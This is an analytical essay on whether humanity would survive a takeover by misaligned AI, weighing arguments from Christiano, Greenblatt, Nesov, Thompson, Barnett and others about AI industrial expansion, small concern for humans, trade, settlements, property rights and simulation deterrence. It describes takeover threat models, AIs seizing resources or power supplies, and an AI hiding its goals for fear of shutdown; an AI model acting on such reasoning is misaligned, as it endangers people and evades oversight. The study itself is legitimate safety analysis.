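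If the AI's industry doubled about every twenty years, as the human economy does, the same growth would take around 250 years. How long an overlooked group survives therefore depends much more on how fast the AI's industry grows, and whether it stops growing, than on how well the group is hidden. Remote people might be left alone for generations if the industry grows slowly, but for only about a decade if it grows fast, even if the AI never learns that they exist.

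Heat is only one of the dangers. One tournament team suggested that an AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, and AISafety.info mentions cooling it almost to absolute zero to make computing more efficient. Another team imagined an AI removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from rusting. These ideas are speculative, and an AI is unlikely to do all of them. But people can survive only within a narrow range of temperatures and air compositions, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to keep Earth within that range.

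The people most likely to survive an attack would have little protection against changes like these. Herders and forest tribes can manage without industry, but they need rain, plants and animals. A submarine crew or a family in a bunker would eventually run out of food or spare parts. Either group could plausibly last for months or years. To last for centuries, people would need a biosphere that still worked or a shelter they could repair and supply indefinitely without attracting attention.

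The superforecasters also gave extinction a higher probability over a longer period. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster then put the chance of human extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The experts' forecast rose only from 6% to 7%. Part of the superforecasters' increase comes from the chance that a disaster begins after 2100, rather than from survivors of an earlier one dying out.

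A group the AI ignored would survive in the long run only if something stopped the AI's expansion or moved it elsewhere. The AI might stop on its own, though if several AIs shared power, all of them would have to stop. Even then, the group would probably have to stay small. AISafety.info notes that remote survivors pose no threat as long as they don't start rebuilding civilisation, so a group that recovered might no longer be ignored.

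A breakdown is a better prospect for the survivors, because it doesn't depend on the AI restraining itself. Rival AIs might destroy one another, or an AI might kill the people who maintained its power supply before its robots could replace them. The breakdown would have to come early, because most of the damage comes in the last few doublings of the extra heat. In the heat calculation, three years before the end, the extra heat is an eighth of its final level and the warming is about nine degrees, which would be terrible but probably survivable in cooler places.

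The AI might instead leave Earth. One tournament team asked why AIs would confine themselves to a single planet when space holds far more resources and machines might have an advantage there. But Earth already has the mines, factories and power plants from which an AI would start. Greenblatt guesses that doing more of the growth in space would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably by less than one, but an AI wholly indifferent to people would have no reason to accept even that. And if the AI left but went on to enclose the Sun, the survivors would lose the daylight their crops need.

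## The case that a little concern for people would be enough

An AI that cared even slightly about people might slow its expansion for their sake, because it would lose very little by waiting. Christiano made this argument in 2023, in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*. Greenblatt turned it into a numerical estimate in September 2025, in the notes for Redwood Research. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov goes further and expects people to survive by default, though he thinks they would get almost none of the universe.

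All three rely on small concern, meaning a motive strong enough for an AI to use about a billionth to a trillionth of its resources to keep people alive. The motive might be a faint liking for people, a reluctance to kill, or the hope of a reward from someone else who wants humans preserved, such as an alien civilisation. Such an AI would still be misaligned and would keep almost everything for itself.

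### The cost of waiting

Christiano guesses that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of that gain would come from avoiding a delay, since keeping people alive means slowing the industrial growth that would otherwise kill them. Christiano expects the delay to be closer to a month than a year.

The delay matters because the universe is expanding. A probe that left Earth today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away. That limit shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the cosmic endowment lost each year is about three times the share of the radius lost:

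3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 part in 5.5 billion

At this rate, giving up a billionth of the endowment would allow a delay of about five and a half years, and giving up a trillionth would allow about two days. The table applies this rate to the delays Greenblatt expects from preserving Earth and from using shelters, but takes the figure for uploads directly from Greenblatt.

| What the AI preserves | Likely delay | Share of the endowment lost |
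|---|---|---|
| A livable Earth, with more of the growth in space | Under 3 years, probably under 1 | Probably under 1 part in 5.5 billion |
| People in shelters | Under 1 year, probably under 1 month | Probably under 1 part in 66 billion |
| Uploads only | The time it takes to collect and scan people | Perhaps 1 part in a trillion |

Once people are safe, looking after them takes almost no additional resources. On Nesov's count of 4 billion galaxies, with about a hundred billion stars in each, a month's delay loses the AI about six billion stars. Letting humanity keep one star forever is a trivial loss by comparison, unless the AI particularly wants resources close to Earth.

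An AI could keep the delay short by expanding at full speed until it had the factories to build shelters, pausing while it moved everyone inside, and then finishing the expansion. The oceans might boil, but the people in the shelters would live. Uploading people would save less time than one might expect, because the AI would still have to find and scan them before its industry killed them. In the discussion of the notes, Greenblatt estimated that keeping bodies alive would take between one and a thousand times the resources that uploads would. One reader found that implausibly low, since an AI could store the scans indefinitely.

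If the AI's technology develops faster, sparing humans delays the AI less. Christiano says that on views like Soares's, which he finds implausible, the delay would be hours or days. So people who expect the most sudden takeover should also expect sparing humans to cause the shortest delay.

### Reasons to expect some concern

Christiano points out that people would spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's yearly income, about $100, on many things that bring them no profit. They protect the environment, avoid killing strangers they hardly care about, and show respect to gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI would have more obvious reasons to take some interest in humans, who created it, dealt with it constantly and once ran the world. Christiano thinks minds generally form their preferences messily, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence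 that an AI wouldn't care at all. He could accept a 50% chance that it would care slightly, but not one as low as 10%.

In another exchange with Soares, Christiano added that humans are the only intelligent species available as evidence, and that they devote more than a millionth of their resources to the wishes of weaker creatures. Evolution did not obviously select for this. AI developers, by contrast, train their systems to imitate people and reward them for treating people well. Christiano accepted one opposing argument, that evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI after it becomes highly capable. If kindness lowers an AI's reward by enough for long enough, training will remove it.

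Soares doubted that people really care about other creatures in this way. If he could satisfy the wishes of every fish for $5, he would rather spend the money on turning the fish into something better. By the end of the exchange, he had moved somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would warp existing people rather than kill them.

One species is weak evidence about minds in general. But Christiano only needs to show that nobody can be nearly certain AIs will be completely indifferent to people, and the human example does count against that certainty.

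### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt asks how many people would die if an AI takeover happened. All the probabilities are personal judgements, and Greenblatt describes the notes they come from as low-effort and very speculative.

The estimate begins with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt attributes about 60% of this confidence to trade with outside parties and 40% to the AI being slightly kind. He gives kindness by itself roughly a 50% chance. If effective trade had, for example, an independent 70% chance, the chance of at least one of the two would be 85%.

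Greenblatt then allows a 20% chance that a small motive exists but fails to save people:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

That is roughly a 70% chance that the AI has a sufficient motive. Greenblatt also gives a 30% chance that the AI cares much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of its resources on people. A motive that strong would overcome most obstacles, so the chance of failure falls from 20% to about 15%, and the chance of a sufficient motive rises to about 72%. The possibility that AIs don't want rapid growth raises that chance slightly more.

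This leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The 15% matches the chance that the AI has no motive to spare people, which fits Greenblatt's belief that such an AI would cause extinction. On average, expansion kills about 30% of people. Half of those deaths come from extinction, and the rest are split about equally between cases where most people die and cases where fewer do.

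An AI might also want to kill people, or to change them in a way that amounts to killing them. Humans are so prominent in training data that an AI could pick up strange preferences about them. Or it might harm people to carry out a threat against another party that cares about them. Greenblatt considers all this unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably drop such a specific preference.

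| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction die; about 30% of people die on average |
| Hostile motives | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The struggle for power | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average |

If the three causes are independent, humanity avoids extinction with a probability of 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78%. That implies a 22% chance of extinction, which Greenblatt puts at roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die. Expected deaths are therefore:

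(0.25 × 100%) + (0.75 × 35%) ≈ 51%

Greenblatt rounds this to 50%. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the 85% at the start. A critic in the discussion of the Redwood Research notes, who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions, put the chance of the AI having any concern at all at no more than 10–15%. The critic gave 1% to preferences acquired in training, 1% to bargains with humans in other branches of reality, and 5–10% to dealings with aliens. The figure for training is low because the critic thinks developers could make an AI care about people properly only if alignment had mostly worked, in which case there would probably be no takeover.

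Replacing the 85% with the critic's figure, and changing nothing else, raises the chance of extinction from about a quarter to nearly 90%. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people, and later cut this to about 20%. Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements about these numbers should change what anyone does, since a takeover would be a disaster under any of them.

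### Impatience, races and neglected priorities

An AI might care about people enough to spend a billionth of its resources on them and still let them die. Greenblatt's 20% covers three ways this could happen.

The AI might be impatient. If it values each year 1% less than the year before, a month's delay loses it about one part in 1,200 of everything it wants, roughly 55 million times what a perfectly patient AI would lose from the same delay. To keep the loss below a billionth, the AI would have to discount the future by less than one part in 80 million a year. An AI with a 1% discount would also have little use for distant galaxies, which take billions of years to reach, so it would want nearby matter and energy, starting with Earth.

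Greenblatt replies that an impatient AI is less likely to attempt a takeover, because much of what it wanted might have lost its value by the time it won, so it would be more willing to accept a deal from people. That is true of a very impatient AI, but a discount of 1% a year would hardly deter one that could take over within a few years. Mild impatience therefore looks like a more serious problem for the argument than the 20% suggests. Only the much stronger motive, for which the AI would give up a thousandth of its resources, would outweigh what it would lose by waiting.

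An AI also loses more by waiting when it is racing other AIs, which is why Christiano worries most about conflict between them. If industry doubles every year, an AI that pauses for a month ends up about 6% smaller than a competitor that carries on. If industry doubles every week, a four-week pause leaves it at a sixteenth of the competitor's size. The danger disappears if the AIs can agree to pause together, and some readers expected capable AIs to settle their disputes this way. One of them added that AIs dividing up the universe might forget to include humanity in the negotiations.

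An AI might also never get round to acting on such a weak motive. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their other work, because arranging to do so takes more effort than the priorities seem to deserve. Greenblatt thinks this would be easier for an AI that was already reorganising the planet. Another writer argued that even working out how much sunlight to leave for humanity would use more of the AI's resources than the sunlight was worth. But a billionth of the endowment is about four galaxies, which would supply far more resources than that calculation needs.

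### Preferring survival and paying for it

A reader of Greenblatt's notes raised a more basic objection, that an AI could sincerely prefer a universe with people in it and still always find a better use for the resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents doesn't spend 1% of their grocery budget on apples. If the two cost about the same, they buy only peaches. Even a shopper who likes some variety might buy their five favourite fruits and no apples.

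The reader concluded that Greenblatt had the default backwards. Saving Earth might take only a billionth of the endowment, but that is still whole galaxies. An AI would give them up only if it had a special reason to, such as a strong taste for variety or valuing each additional galaxy less than the last.

A reader of the Redwood Research notes imagined an AI that values the use of one star at 1,000 points and loses one point for each person it kills. Killing all eight billion people would lose it as many points as giving up eight million stars, so it would leave people the solar system if that were all they needed. But by Nesov's count of galaxies, the AI loses about eight million stars for each hour of delay, so it would put off building for only about an hour to spare humanity.

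Greenblatt answered that such an AI has only a slight preference, not small concern. An AI with small concern will, by definition, give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources when it has to choose, while the AI in the example would give up only about one part in 50 trillion. Greenblatt also denied assuming that the AI would lose interest in extra galaxies or want variety. People often act on motives that don't depend on how much they could gain. Greenblatt suggested that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth for another galaxy.

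The reply fixes the argument's logic, but it requires a stronger motive. The motive is now small only as a fraction, and in absolute terms it has to be strong enough for the AI to give up billions of stars. The 85% must therefore be the probability of a motive that strong, whereas many of the reasons for expecting an AI to care about people support only a weaker one. For example, a training set full of human writing makes it plausible that an AI would rather have people than not, other things being equal, but it is much less clear that the AI would give up a galaxy for them.

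Whether an AI would use resources to keep people alive depends on what it prefers. Greenblatt accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not keep people alive, because it would have no reason to favour whatever was already using the matter. An AI that wanted only computation, for example, would use the matter for computing instead. One reader estimated that the material needed to keep a person comfortable for a second could do as much computing as all of today's computers would do in three billion years.

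An AI that objected to killing, or respected the wishes of those who already exist, would leave humans alone because they were already there, though it would see no need to create them in an empty universe. It would do the same for a race of octopus people. The size of the cosmic endowment would hardly matter to it, just as a person who won't rob a neighbour wouldn't start because the neighbour got richer. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought that training on human culture would plausibly produce respect for the boundaries of other beings.

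An AI might also contain many competing motives that each control a share of its resources. If one part in a billion favoured people, people could get about a billionth of the resources. According to the fruit objection, this picture fits humans but is a poor fit for AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for achieving results. Another reader gave about a 50% chance that an AI would pursue only its top motive once it could reflect on its goals.

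Long plans could further reduce the effect of a slight motive. A model asked to pick from a list might choose to save Earth, because it would give that option some probability. But carrying out the choice could take many steps, and at each one the model could turn to something it wanted more. If it had a 90% chance of sticking to the plan at each step, it would complete a hundred steps only about 0.003% of the time. A determined agent wouldn't waver like this, but it might never have acted on the weaker motive.

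The fruit critic also asked why only the small motives that favour human survival should count. An AI might have an equally faint wish to make Earth beautiful, or to maximise obedience to the law, and act on it in a way that killed everyone. Greenblatt allows for hostile motives in the estimate, and notes that an AI could destroy Earth for some other purpose while keeping the people alive elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that other preferences could also distort the AI's concern for people.

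### Disempowerment as the default

Nesov thinks the AIs in charge would probably have this minimal concern. The essay compares this concern to how people might feel about an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Few people would let the octopuses die out, or treat them badly, if protecting them took almost no resources and carried no risk.

Nesov expects life under such AIs to be good. People mistreat farm animals because they want cheap meat and eggs, but a superintelligence would want nothing from people, so it would gain nothing by keeping them in poor conditions. It would also have the skill to look after them, and could manage whatever matter it set aside for humanity as well as physics allows.

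Humanity would always have only a small share of matter and computing power, the resources a superintelligence cannot invent more of. No human mind could grow to rival the AIs in charge. In the very distant future, when the stars have burned out and matter may decay, a small share would also limit how long a civilisation could last.

Nesov traces the AIs' concern back to the first systems that can develop technology without human help. Companies will have trained these systems on human writing and human judgements of good behaviour. As they grow more sensible than people, they might worry that a superintelligence would not share their values either, and so hold back its development until they knew how to align it. A superintelligence built after this pause would inherit their values, including whatever regard they had for humanity.

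A commenter on the essay thought this unlikely, and expected any capable AI to speed up progress rather than delay it. The commenter also called the outcome a fragile balance, because people would go extinct if AIs valued them slightly less and would get a real share of power if AIs valued them slightly more. This second criticism seems weaker. On Greenblatt's figures, an AI's concern could range from a billionth of its resources to a thousandth, and people would survive without power across most of that millionfold range, so the balance is fragile only for an AI whose concern is near the bottom.

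Nesov thinks most of the danger lies in the transition, before AIs have an overwhelming advantage, when sparing people takes substantial resources and is risky. When questioned, Nesov agreed that the argument requires minimal alignment, and that the small amount of resources needed for human survival supports it only up to a point. The word "baseline" in the title therefore depends on a claim about what training puts into AIs, which experiments can partly test. If that claim is right, the rest of the argument is fairly strong.

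### How people treat other species

In the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, one reader cited extinct species and the fate of indigenous peoples as evidence that powerful groups don't protect weak ones. Another answered that people do spend some of their resources on saving endangered species, and that the same share of an AI's resources would be enough to save humanity.

The world spent $220 billion in 2023 on nature-based solutions, which are projects that protect, restore or use nature, according to UN News' *For every $1 spent protecting nature, $30 goes to destroying it* (2026). Meeting global goals on biodiversity, climate and land would take $571 billion a year, or about 0.5% of the world's economic output, according to *UNEP Report Calls for Increase in NbS Investment to Meet Global Goals*, from the environmental policy institute IISD. Current spending is therefore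 about 0.2% of output, nearly two million times the billionth of output that small concern requires.

Some of that money has little to do with concern for other species. The projects UN News describes include planting greenery to cool cities and making building materials that absorb carbon, both of which serve people. But even if only a thousandth of the spending came from such concern, that thousandth would still be about two thousand times a billionth of output.

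Species die out anyway because the spending doesn't cover the cost of saving them. The same year, $7.3 trillion went to activities that damage nature, over thirty times as much as went to protecting it. People pay less than half of what their own conservation goals require. Farms and cities also need the land that wild animals live on, so saving a species can mean giving up something valuable for as long as the species exists. Nesov argues that the endangered species are those that are expensive to protect, hard to track, or harmful to human activities. A superintelligence would know exactly where people were and could easily keep them from doing damage. If Greenblatt's estimates are right, humanity would be among the species that took the fewest resources to save.

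The record is therefore encouraging about how much a powerful species will spend on weaker ones, if AIs resemble people in this respect, but less encouraging about how many individuals would survive. Conservationists usually count a species as saved if a viable population survives, even if most of the animals have died. Most of the horse population disappeared after cars replaced them, as Soares notes in *But why would the AI kill us?*, and many of the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around. An AI with the same attitude might be content with a few thousand humans. Collecting a few thousand would also be much faster than collecting eight billion, so an AI willing to wait only two days might save a small group and let everyone else die.

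## Survival because people are useful or costly to attack

An AI with no concern for people might still keep them alive out of self-interest. People might make something it wants, or a war against them might destroy more than the AI would gain. Conquerors have often taxed the people they conquered instead of killing them, because they needed people to grow crops. If the same reasoning held for a superintelligence, survival wouldn't depend on which goals training had given it, since nearly any goal gives an AI some use for resources.

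### Thompson's model

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) imagines a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it.

If governments can still punish the AI, it buys what it wants instead of stealing it, as long as people would lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it. Thompson then assumes an AI so strong that punishment has no effect, and works through three cases, each worse for people than the one before.

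In the first case, several equally strong AIs rule separate territories, and people can move between them. The local AI can take everything people have at once, or it can skim, taking part each year and leaving them enough that they stay. If it takes everything, some people leave for a rival that steals less, and the AI collects less in every later year.

Let S be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, T what it gets each year from skimming, and s what it gets each year after people have left. Thompson assumes that S is larger than T and T is larger than s. The AI values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, so a δ close to 1 means a patient AI. It skims if skimming forever is worth at least as much as one big theft followed by poor years:

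T ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs ÷ (1 − δ)

This simplifies to:

δ ≥ (S − T) ÷ (S − s)

Suppose S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20. The right-hand side is 40 ÷ 80, or one half, so the AI skims if it values next year at least half as much as this year. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because software has no natural lifespan.

In the second case, a single AI rules and nobody can leave. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler who expects to keep a territory has an interest in its prosperity. If the AI takes everything, people lose their reason to produce much, and its takings fall to s as before. The condition is the same, except that T is now a yearly tax. Life under this AI could be grim, since people get nothing in return for the tax. Thompson accepts that the reasoning also applies to slavery, where a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education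 only as far as they raised output.

The third case is an AI that gets only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have shaky claims to the same people. Here Thompson draws on research by Peter Leeson, another economist, into banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only what they need to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. An AI that wants more zinc has to pay for it in advance. Let E be the value of the purchase to the AI, I the value of ignoring people and doing something else, and β its discount for the wait between payment and delivery. The AI pays if:

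βE ≥ I

Otherwise it ignores people, and they carry on at subsistence.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish nor escape the AI, and the AI is impatient. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on assumptions about the value of human work.

### What the model takes for granted

The crucial assumption in the first two cases is that T is larger than s, meaning that the AI gets more from the territory by taxing people than it would after driving them away or ruining them. That is reasonable if only people can work the mines. But suppose the AI has robots that would yield 80 a year from the same land, after their own costs. In the example above, the AI would now skim only if δ were at least (100 − 60) ÷ (100 − 80) = 2, but δ can't exceed 1. The AI therefore takes everything, however patient it is. Patience even strengthens its reason to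 do so, because a patient AI puts more weight on the later years, when the robots would bring it more than taxing people would.

The third case assumes that people whom the AI ignores stay alive. But if the AI expands its industry without regard for people, its factories could heat the planet enough to kill them. Thompson also doesn't let the AI force people to work, although a bandit with some time to spare could threaten anyone who refused.

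Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people as a side effect, and suggests that people could pay the AI to do less harm, as neighbours might pay a factory to pollute less. It is hard to see what they could offer, since the AI would either need nothing from them, and so have no reason to accept, or want something they already own, which it would be strong enough to take.

So the model proves that a patient AI has reason not to ruin people if it needs what they will produce in future. Thompson relies on comparative advantage, in a footnote, to explain why a superintelligence would need human output at all.

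### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours to get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
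| Hours to get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, which leaves each country with the 30 buns and 30 hot dogs it wanted. The arithmetic is right. Compared with making everything itself, Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five, although Freedonia is faster at both jobs. Both save time because a hot dog takes Freedonia as long to make as 2.25 buns, but takes Sylvania only as long as 1.5.

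The example doesn't show that the Sylvanians can earn a living. If they could work only 40 hours in total, trade would help, but they would still go short of food.

Comparative advantage also doesn't show that trade is Freedonia's best option. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If it could save two hours by seizing Sylvania's fields, it would do better to seize them. Comparative advantage can't rule this out, because it is calculated on the assumption that both countries go on existing. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of North America, where the land may have been worth at least as much to the settlers as the labour of the people living on it. An AI would face the same choice between trading for humanity's work and taking the sunlight that falls on Earth. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could turn that sunlight into more of what a superintelligence values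 than the superintelligence could itself.

Wages can fall below what a person needs to live on even without any seizure of land. Matthew Barnett, of the AI company Mechanize, made this argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). If AIs can do every job, each new AI adds to the supply of labour. Better technology may keep wages up for many years, but eventually invention slows, land and energy run short, and wages fall towards the cost of running an AI, which could be well below the cost of feeding a human. Barnett guessed a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. People could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

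### What happened to the horses

Horses had a comparative advantage too. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how they kept their jobs through earlier waves of technology. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester; by 1833, after the railway opened, only one did. But goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

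The internal combustion engine could eventually replace horses in nearly all their work. The US horse population had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960.

The essay explains the decline with the example of a farmer who has three acres to plough each day and rents out any spare capacity for transport. A horse can plough one acre a day or move five tons a mile. A tractor can plough five acres or move 50 tons a mile. Ploughing is the horse's comparative advantage, and if it ploughs one of the three acres, the tractor has time to move another ten tons a mile. But once feeding and housing the horse costs more than the extra transport earns, the farmer is better off without it.

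Most of the decline in horses and mules on American farms presumably came from breeding fewer foals. In 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only about 6% of the animals that disappeared from farms, partly because many farmers were attached to their old animals. A human population that no longer produced enough to cover its upkeep might likewise shrink through fewer births rather than mass killing.

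Unlike horses, people can own things and use new tools. *What about the horses* argues that technology and capital will therefore keep raising human productivity. A commenter replied that nobody would equip a human worker if the 100 watts needed to keep that person alive could run an AI that did the job much better.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that whether people remain useful to an AI depends on which resource it lacks. If it has plenty of energy but too few computer chips, it could hire people to maintain its machines and save its chips for harder problems. People don't need chips to live, so the AI could pay them in energy or medicines. This could continue however clever the AI became. If energy is scarce, people compete with the AI for it, and the AI does better to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

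A shortage of chips seems more likely early on, while factories are catching up with demand. An AI that could build chips as fast as it could power them would be short of energy instead, and one trying to capture all the Sun's light would certainly be short of energy. So comparative advantage could plausibly protect people for a few years or decades, but it is poor protection in the long run.

### A negotiated settlement

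Barnett expects misaligned AIs to settle with people, whatever happens to human wages, because war destroys things that both sides want. If an AI was certain to win a war that would destroy 2% of the world's resources, it would end up with 98%. Both sides would do better under a deal that gave the AI more than 98% and left people something.

Barnett also doubts that any single AI will be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments. He expects AIs with unusual goals to seek legal rights, take jobs and buy what they want, as people with unusual goals do now. A plan to seize power might fail or leak, especially if it needed many allies. *Consider granting AIs freedom* adds that an AI with legal rights could negotiate openly, whereas one that fears being shut down has reason to hide its goals. Barnett puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5%, assuming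 AI transforms the economy this century.

If the AIs largely kept such a deal, people would have survived a misaligned AI without a takeover in Greenblatt's sense.

Similarly, an AI sure of victory has no reason to concede more than it would lose in the war, so people's share can't exceed the damage they could do. In the example, that is 2%. Shared equally, 2% of today's world output would be roughly $300 a year per person. Barnett thinks people could be well off with a very small share, and they could be if the economy were much larger. But it would have to grow fiftyfold before 2% of it equalled all of today's output. That would take about six years if the economy doubled every year, and over a century at its present growth rate.

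Land would be a problem too. At the population density of Bangladesh, eight billion people would need about 4% of the world's land, but farming currently takes up nearly half of all habitable land. An AI trying to expand quickly would need Earth's resources most at the start, when people would find it hardest to give them up. A settlement with the AI might therefore save only part of humanity, or leave nearly everyone much poorer than today.

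People could ask for more if they could threaten more damage. Salib and Goldstein mention a system that would automatically destroy things the AI values if the AI attacked. But an AI with copies and factories in enough places might lose less from even a full nuclear strike than it would spend supporting humanity.

Both sides would also have to trust the deal. Political scientists blame wars between rational opponents mainly on uncertainty about each other's strength, on promises that neither side can guarantee to keep, and occasionally on prizes that nobody can divide. Barnett sees no good reason to expect these problems between people and AIs. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that the first two are especially likely, partly because people find it hard to measure what an AI can do or to understand how it works inside.

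Making promises credible looks harder than proving strength. An AI that could easily win might demonstrate its strength, but that strength would keep growing after the deal, so each year it would lose less by breaking its word. Salib and Goldstein point out that no court could enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because after a breach there might be no courts and nobody left to sue.

### When AIs no longer need people

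Salib and Goldstein propose relying on many small promises instead of one enormous one. They would let AIs own property, sue for damages and make enforceable contracts, such as one exchanging a vaccine for computing time. In their model, a side that attacks an unsuspecting opponent gains 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing, while each trade gives each side 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than it would have by attacking.

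The paper leaves out impatience and says that including it would generally just mean more trades, but that is true only if the impatience is very slight. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000. The discount has to be below 0.06% per trade for peace to be the better choice. Frequent trading could keep the discount that low, but people would also have to remain worth trading with.

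Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails once people have nothing to offer. The prospect of that could undermine cooperation earlier, because their model requires that neither side knows when the trading will end. If both knew the date on which robots would replace human workers, each would benefit from attacking just before it. Each would then want to attack a little earlier than the other, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier date back to the present. An uncertain date is safer, but it still makes each future trade less likely to happen, so both sides give future trade less weight, as they would if they were impatient.

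It is therefore fairly easy to explain why people would be protected while AIs need them, at least if they do work the AIs can't yet do. For that protection to last, AIs need a reason to keep respecting people who are no longer useful. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that the AIs' own need for secure property gives them one. If AIs own shares, land and savings, and rely on one another to respect them, then robbing humanity would show each AI that it might be robbed next. Assadi notes that the other 49 American states could change the constitution and seize Alaska's wealth, about a trillion dollars, and thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards.

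In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) asked why AIs couldn't deny property rights only to owners who produce nothing. Assadi answered that today's productive AI will one day be obsolete, so a rule against useless owners would threaten every AI in turn. He also asked why, if AIs might avoid obsolescence through upgrades, people couldn't do the same. Filan thought upgrades would probably be easier for AIs because their inner workings are easier to inspect. Assadi replied that uploaded human minds should share that advantage.

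That exchange omits another way an AI could avoid obsolescence, which is to hand its wealth to a newer model with the same goals. If AIs can do that reliably and people can't, a rule that only the productive may own things would threaten AIs much less.

Assadi accepts that the protection fails if one AI rapidly outgrows everyone else, since it would need no one's trust. It also fails if AIs become so good at coordinating that they can rob people and still trust one another. Assadi gives only a 5–10% chance to an explosion of progress driven by AIs improving their own software. If that estimate is too low, the case for property rights is weaker.

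History offers some support for the idea that gradual integration protects the weaker side. Assadi's clearest example of a seizure that benefited the stronger side is Tasmania, where British colonists with far better technology arrived suddenly, killed many of the Aboriginal inhabitants and exiled most of the rest. The two groups had never shared a legal system. But the Cherokee had treaties with the United States, and many had adopted its methods of farming, yet the United States still removed them from their lands in the 1830s. Assadi argues that the removal was a mistake even for the Americans, because other tribes stopped trusting their offers and the wars that followed were expensive. Those losses came too late to help the Cherokee. The prospect of such losses protects people only if the stronger side foresees them and cares enough about them.

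A balance among AIs might enforce the rules more dependably. Weaker AIs could defend human property because they would be the next targets, and people could move to whichever territory treated them best. But competition also pushes each AI to expand faster, which is the main reason Christiano fears conflict between them. Unless the AIs also agreed to limit pollution, the planet could become too hot to live on even if people kept legal title to all their property.

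AIs that ran the government wouldn't need to steal, either. They could tax land so heavily that anyone who couldn't put it to the most profitable use would have to give it up, and people farming it for food would be among the first to lose it. Even without such a tax, growing demand from AIs would raise the price of land and energy. This could make people who owned plenty of either very rich, but those who owned neither would depend on relatives, charity, or a government still willing to tax the AIs for their sake.

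## Survival through bargains with distant civilisations or simulators

Even if people had nothing to offer a misaligned AI, it might spare them in exchange for something from an alien civilisation, or from a more successful humanity running a simulation that the AI suspects it is in. Such deals account for about 60% of Greenblatt's confidence that an AI would have some motive to keep people alive, though they sound far-fetched.

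### Deterring an AI with simulations

In 2007 Rolf Nelson asked on a mailing list how people could influence a rogue AI that they had no power over. In Nelson's example, an AI in 2040 wants only to finish a long calculation and is about to turn the Earth into a computer to do so. Nelson proposed making a public promise in advance. If humanity ended up with a friendly AI instead, people would ask it to build a copy of the rogue AI they had narrowly avoided, give the copy the observations the real one would have had, and see what it did. If the copy tried to destroy humanity, they would switch it off. If it spared people, they would let it finish its calculation. A real rogue AI that had read the promise couldn't be sure it wasn't the copy.

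Nelson's blog, which includes the post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), calculates how much the AI would need to doubt that its world is real. Suppose it values complete control of the world at 1, and control that leaves people alone at 0.999. If it ignores people, it gets 1 in the real world and 0 in the simulation. If it spares them, it gets 0.999 either way. Sparing them is therefore the better choice if it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is above one in a thousand.

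The plan works only if the simulators can grant or withhold what the AI wants. A calculation is just as good inside a simulation, but an AI that wants real paperclips gains nothing from simulated ones, so it loses nothing if the simulators switch the simulation off. Nelson noted that the plan could also fail if the AI destroyed the world before it thought about simulations, or if its makers programmed it to assume that its world is real. He thought the plan had a small but not negligible chance of working.

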